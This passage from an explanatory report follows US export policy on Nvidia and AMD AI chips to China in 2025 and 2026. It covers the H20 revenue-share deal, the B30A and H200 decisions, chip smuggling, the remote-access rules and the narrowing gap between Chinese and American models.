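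Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, which was the administration's best defense of the deal, but they had little choice because they could not sell the chips without a license. Lawfare wrote that the deal "appears to function as an export tax". On 15 August, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer wrote to Trump that the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", Domino Theory reported.

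A court could rule on the payment only if someone with the right to sue did so, and Nvidia had little reason to challenge a deal that reopened its Chinese market. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who favored selling chips to China, also considered the payment unconstitutional but suggested the government might collect it anyway if nobody could bring a case. Mowshowitz warned that a court might instead forbid the payment after Nvidia got its licenses, in which case China would get the chips but the US government would not get its 15 percent.

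## What happened after August 2025

China had begun to object to the H20 before the United States issued its first license for the chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to question it about the chip's security, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator alleged that the chip had tracking and shutdown functions and cited American AI experts as its source, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials also asked Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American processors.

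By 13 August, a few weeks after Nvidia had warned of short supply, the state newspaper China Daily was describing demand as tepid in *Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025), carried by Asia News Network. Because the article came from a state newspaper and cited unnamed industry sources, it is weak evidence of demand among Chinese companies, but it did show those companies what the government wanted. Later that month, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the chip.

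At the end of August, Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July, and it left them out of its $54 billion forecast for the next quarter, as Bishop (2025) noted in *No Nvidia H20 China sales*. It had sold about $650 million worth of H20s to one customer outside China. In September, China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips.

China's refusal of the H20 counted against the administration's theory that sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had warned that the theory clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. The refusal also raised doubts about critics' claims that China badly needed the chip. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, another DeepLearning.AI article, interpreted the ban as a sign that China's chip industry had advanced far enough to do without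 American designs. Mowshowitz, in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* (2025), suggested instead that Beijing underrated AI, wanted to save face or was bargaining for something better. Wildeford's August warning about surrendering an advantage remained largely untested, because Chinese labs couldn't benefit from chips that stayed out of China.

### What the H20 deal yielded

In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter ending in October and that large orders had never come. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, compared with the 1.3 million that Chinese customers had on order in the spring.

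Fifteen percent of Nvidia's $50 million in sales would have been $7.5 million, but it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it. In August, Kress had described the payment only as something officials expected, according to Fortune. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its payment would have been about $59 million, but no public account confirms that AMD paid either. At most, the deal raised a small fraction of the $2 billion that critics had already considered too little.

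### The B30A

The next dispute was over the B30A, a much stronger chip. Trump had said on 11 August that he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. The B30A would reportedly have half the processing power and half the memory of the B300, Nvidia's best chip, for about half the price. Halving a chip does little to restrict a buyer who can link twice as many together. The Institute for Progress estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

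The institute also estimated that B30A sales could cut the American lead in computing power from 31 times to under 4 times. It expected American companies to make chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and assumed that the United States would get three quarters of them, or about 5.2 million. Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1. If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, it would gain another 1.13 million, bringing its total to 1.3 million and the ratio to just under 4. In the institute's most extreme case, where China took 45 percent of the American industry's output and manufacturers could not make more to compensate, China would have slightly more computing power than the United States.

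The figure of 31 assumes that no chips reach China illegally. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American output, which the institute considered realistic under weak enforcement, the lead would fall to about 12 before any legal sales. The drop from 12 to 4, though still large, is a fairer measure of what the B30A decision alone would have changed. The ratios also count only chips made in 2026, and the institute put the existing American lead in AI supercomputing at about five times.

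The administration decided in November not to export the Blackwell chip to China, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Trump said the United States would not let anybody else have the most advanced AI chips. The decision suited Wildeford's side and weakened the fear that approving H20 sales would lead directly to Blackwell sales.

### The H200 and Wildeford's ranking

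On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government, on conditions that allowed for "continued strong National Security". Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin. The decision gave Huang the permission he had hoped for to sell China a better chip than the H20.

Wildeford's first response, quoted by Mowshowitz, was to wonder what the conditions would be. The Justice Department had just made public a guilty plea in a smuggling case in which it described the H200 as one of the most advanced chips of its kind. "This DOJ really gets it," Wildeford wrote, adding that Trump should listen. Besides the points about China's two-year gain and its undiminished chip development, he argued that large exports would give China all it needed to compete with American AI and cloud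 companies. He also asked whether the United States was getting anything in return, and Mowshowitz inserted a reminder about the 25 percent.

According to the next lines in Mowshowitz's post, the sale would largely give away a "huge compute advantage," and selling the H200 would be "way, way less bad" than selling the B30A but "way, way worse" than selling the H20. Mowshowitz did not mark where Wildeford's words end. The ranking sounds more like Mowshowitz's own comment, so it is safer to treat it as a view Wildeford may share.

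Such a ranking depends on the chips' specifications. The scores below use the measure in the 2023 export rule, and the institute based its B30A figures on reported specifications.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 15,824 | about 30,000 |
| Score relative to the H20 | 1 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Speed on 8-bit numbers relative to the H20 | 1 | 6.7 | about 8.4 |
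| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Extra cost of a training cluster, compared with B300s | no estimate | about 50% | about 20% |

The three chips barely differ in memory bandwidth, so the ranking makes sense only if arithmetic speed, and therefore training, is the main concern. On that view, selling the H20 did limited harm. That judgment is milder than Wildeford's August 2025 warning, although a critic can oppose a small concession because larger ones may follow.

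The ranking is Mowshowitz's, but Wildeford's remarks support the same distinction. His complaint that the H200 was two years ahead of anything China could make does not apply to the H20, because Huawei's 910C was already faster than the H20 at arithmetic.

### Why some sources say 6 and others 13

Published comparisons of the H200 with the H20 can look contradictory. The Institute for Progress wrote "almost 6x", close to CFR's figure, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, also gave a factor of six. The ratio based on the chips' specifications is 6.7 for both 16-bit and 8-bit calculations.

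The figure of 13 comes from *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl, where it refers to the increase in "permitted computing power" under the January 2026 rule. The post's opening gives no calculation, but the figure probably comes from dividing 21,000, the highest score eligible for case-by-case review under the new rule, by 1,600, the score at which the 2023 rule began to restrict the densest chips. The result is 13.1. Both numbers are legal limits, and neither is the score of the H200 or the H20.

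The B30A's score is also about 13 times the H20's, which adds to the confusion. That ratio depends on Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H20 and H200 lack. According to the Institute for Progress, developers were not yet known to train large models with 4-bit numbers in late 2025. With 8-bit numbers, the B30A would have been only about a quarter faster than the H200, so its main advantage would have been its price.

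### From approval to delivery

The Commerce Department issued its H200 rule on 13 January 2026, and Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X the next day. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the two measures combine to work as an export fee. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for independent testing before they go on to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. This at least formally avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had raised doubts about the legality of the 15 percent deal.

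The rule also partly answered Wildeford's question about conditions. Chinese buyers had to adopt compliance procedures, including screening their own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from IAPS, the think tank Wildeford co-founded, argued that the government could not feasibly control who used the chips or for what. It calculated that exporting the maximum of 890,000 chips allowed under the rule would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026.

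Ben Thompson disagreed in Stratechery, calling the approval a good decision and a return to longstanding American policy. Members of Congress mostly sided with the critics. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and let Congress block future licenses.

Very few H200s then reached China. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). CSIS's *Export Controls* attributed the delay to restrictions by both governments. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler still spoke of "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

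The first sizable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center revenue from China at the end of August.

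Those 20,000 chips are about 2 percent of the 890,000 cap, which contradicts forecasts from both sides. The Institute for Progress had expected Beijing's ban on weaker Nvidia chips to end soon and Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers. Sacks and Lutnick had expected American chips to hold the Chinese market. Huang's warning that controls would encourage Chinese alternatives looks more accurate, and Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, had made the same argument about the controls as a whole. But by 2026 Washington was offering a better chip than the H20 and Beijing was rationing it, so American restrictions can't be the only reason Nvidia lost the market.

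No statement by Wildeford about the chip decisions of 2026 has come to light.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also got American computing power through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, the smuggled chips had more than three times the arithmetic power of all the H20s on order in spring 2025. This supports Wildeford's early distrust of Nvidia's assurances about smuggling. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Huang about how Nvidia's chips had reached China and in what numbers. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examined the questions that remained unanswered.

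The controls on physical exports also did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centers abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

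The rule moved policy toward Wildeford's 2025 position that the United States should use its strength in chips to decide who gets computing power, but it did not settle the argument in Washington. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused the government of knowingly protecting loopholes. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group judged that a middle path between deal-making with China and strict enforcement was more likely than either.

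### The gap between Chinese and American models

In June 2026 Axios reported in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that Chinese models were closing the gap in capability and were much cheaper. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models American companies had released. The gap with the strongest American models is larger, because the leading companies keep some models unreleased.

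The July 2025 decision on the H20 explains almost none of this progress because it led to so few deliveries. The 20,000 H200s were too few and arrived too late to explain much either. Smuggled chips, rented chips, earlier stockpiles and Huawei's products all supplied far more computing power, and Chinese developers also found ways to use less of it. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say how large the gap would be under a different chip policy.

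The most direct challenge to Wildeford comes from Z.ai. Wildeford wrote in August 2025 that Z.ai and one other company were not defeating the export controls, but Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5 models on about 100,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and no Nvidia hardware. One of those models, GLM-5.2, led the rankings of openly downloadable models for a time in 2026. Tom's Hardware concluded that the controls had evidently failed.

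That conclusion goes too far. By the Institute for Progress's conversion rates, 100,000 910Bs have the arithmetic power of about 38,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the number of Hopper chips that the American company xAI had in one facility in mid-2025. The training run may also have depended on the dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei. But the run showed that a Chinese lab could train a leading open model on Huawei's chips, which is more than Wildeford's headline suggested was possible.

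Other Chinese labs have not made that switch. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to Nvidia's chips.
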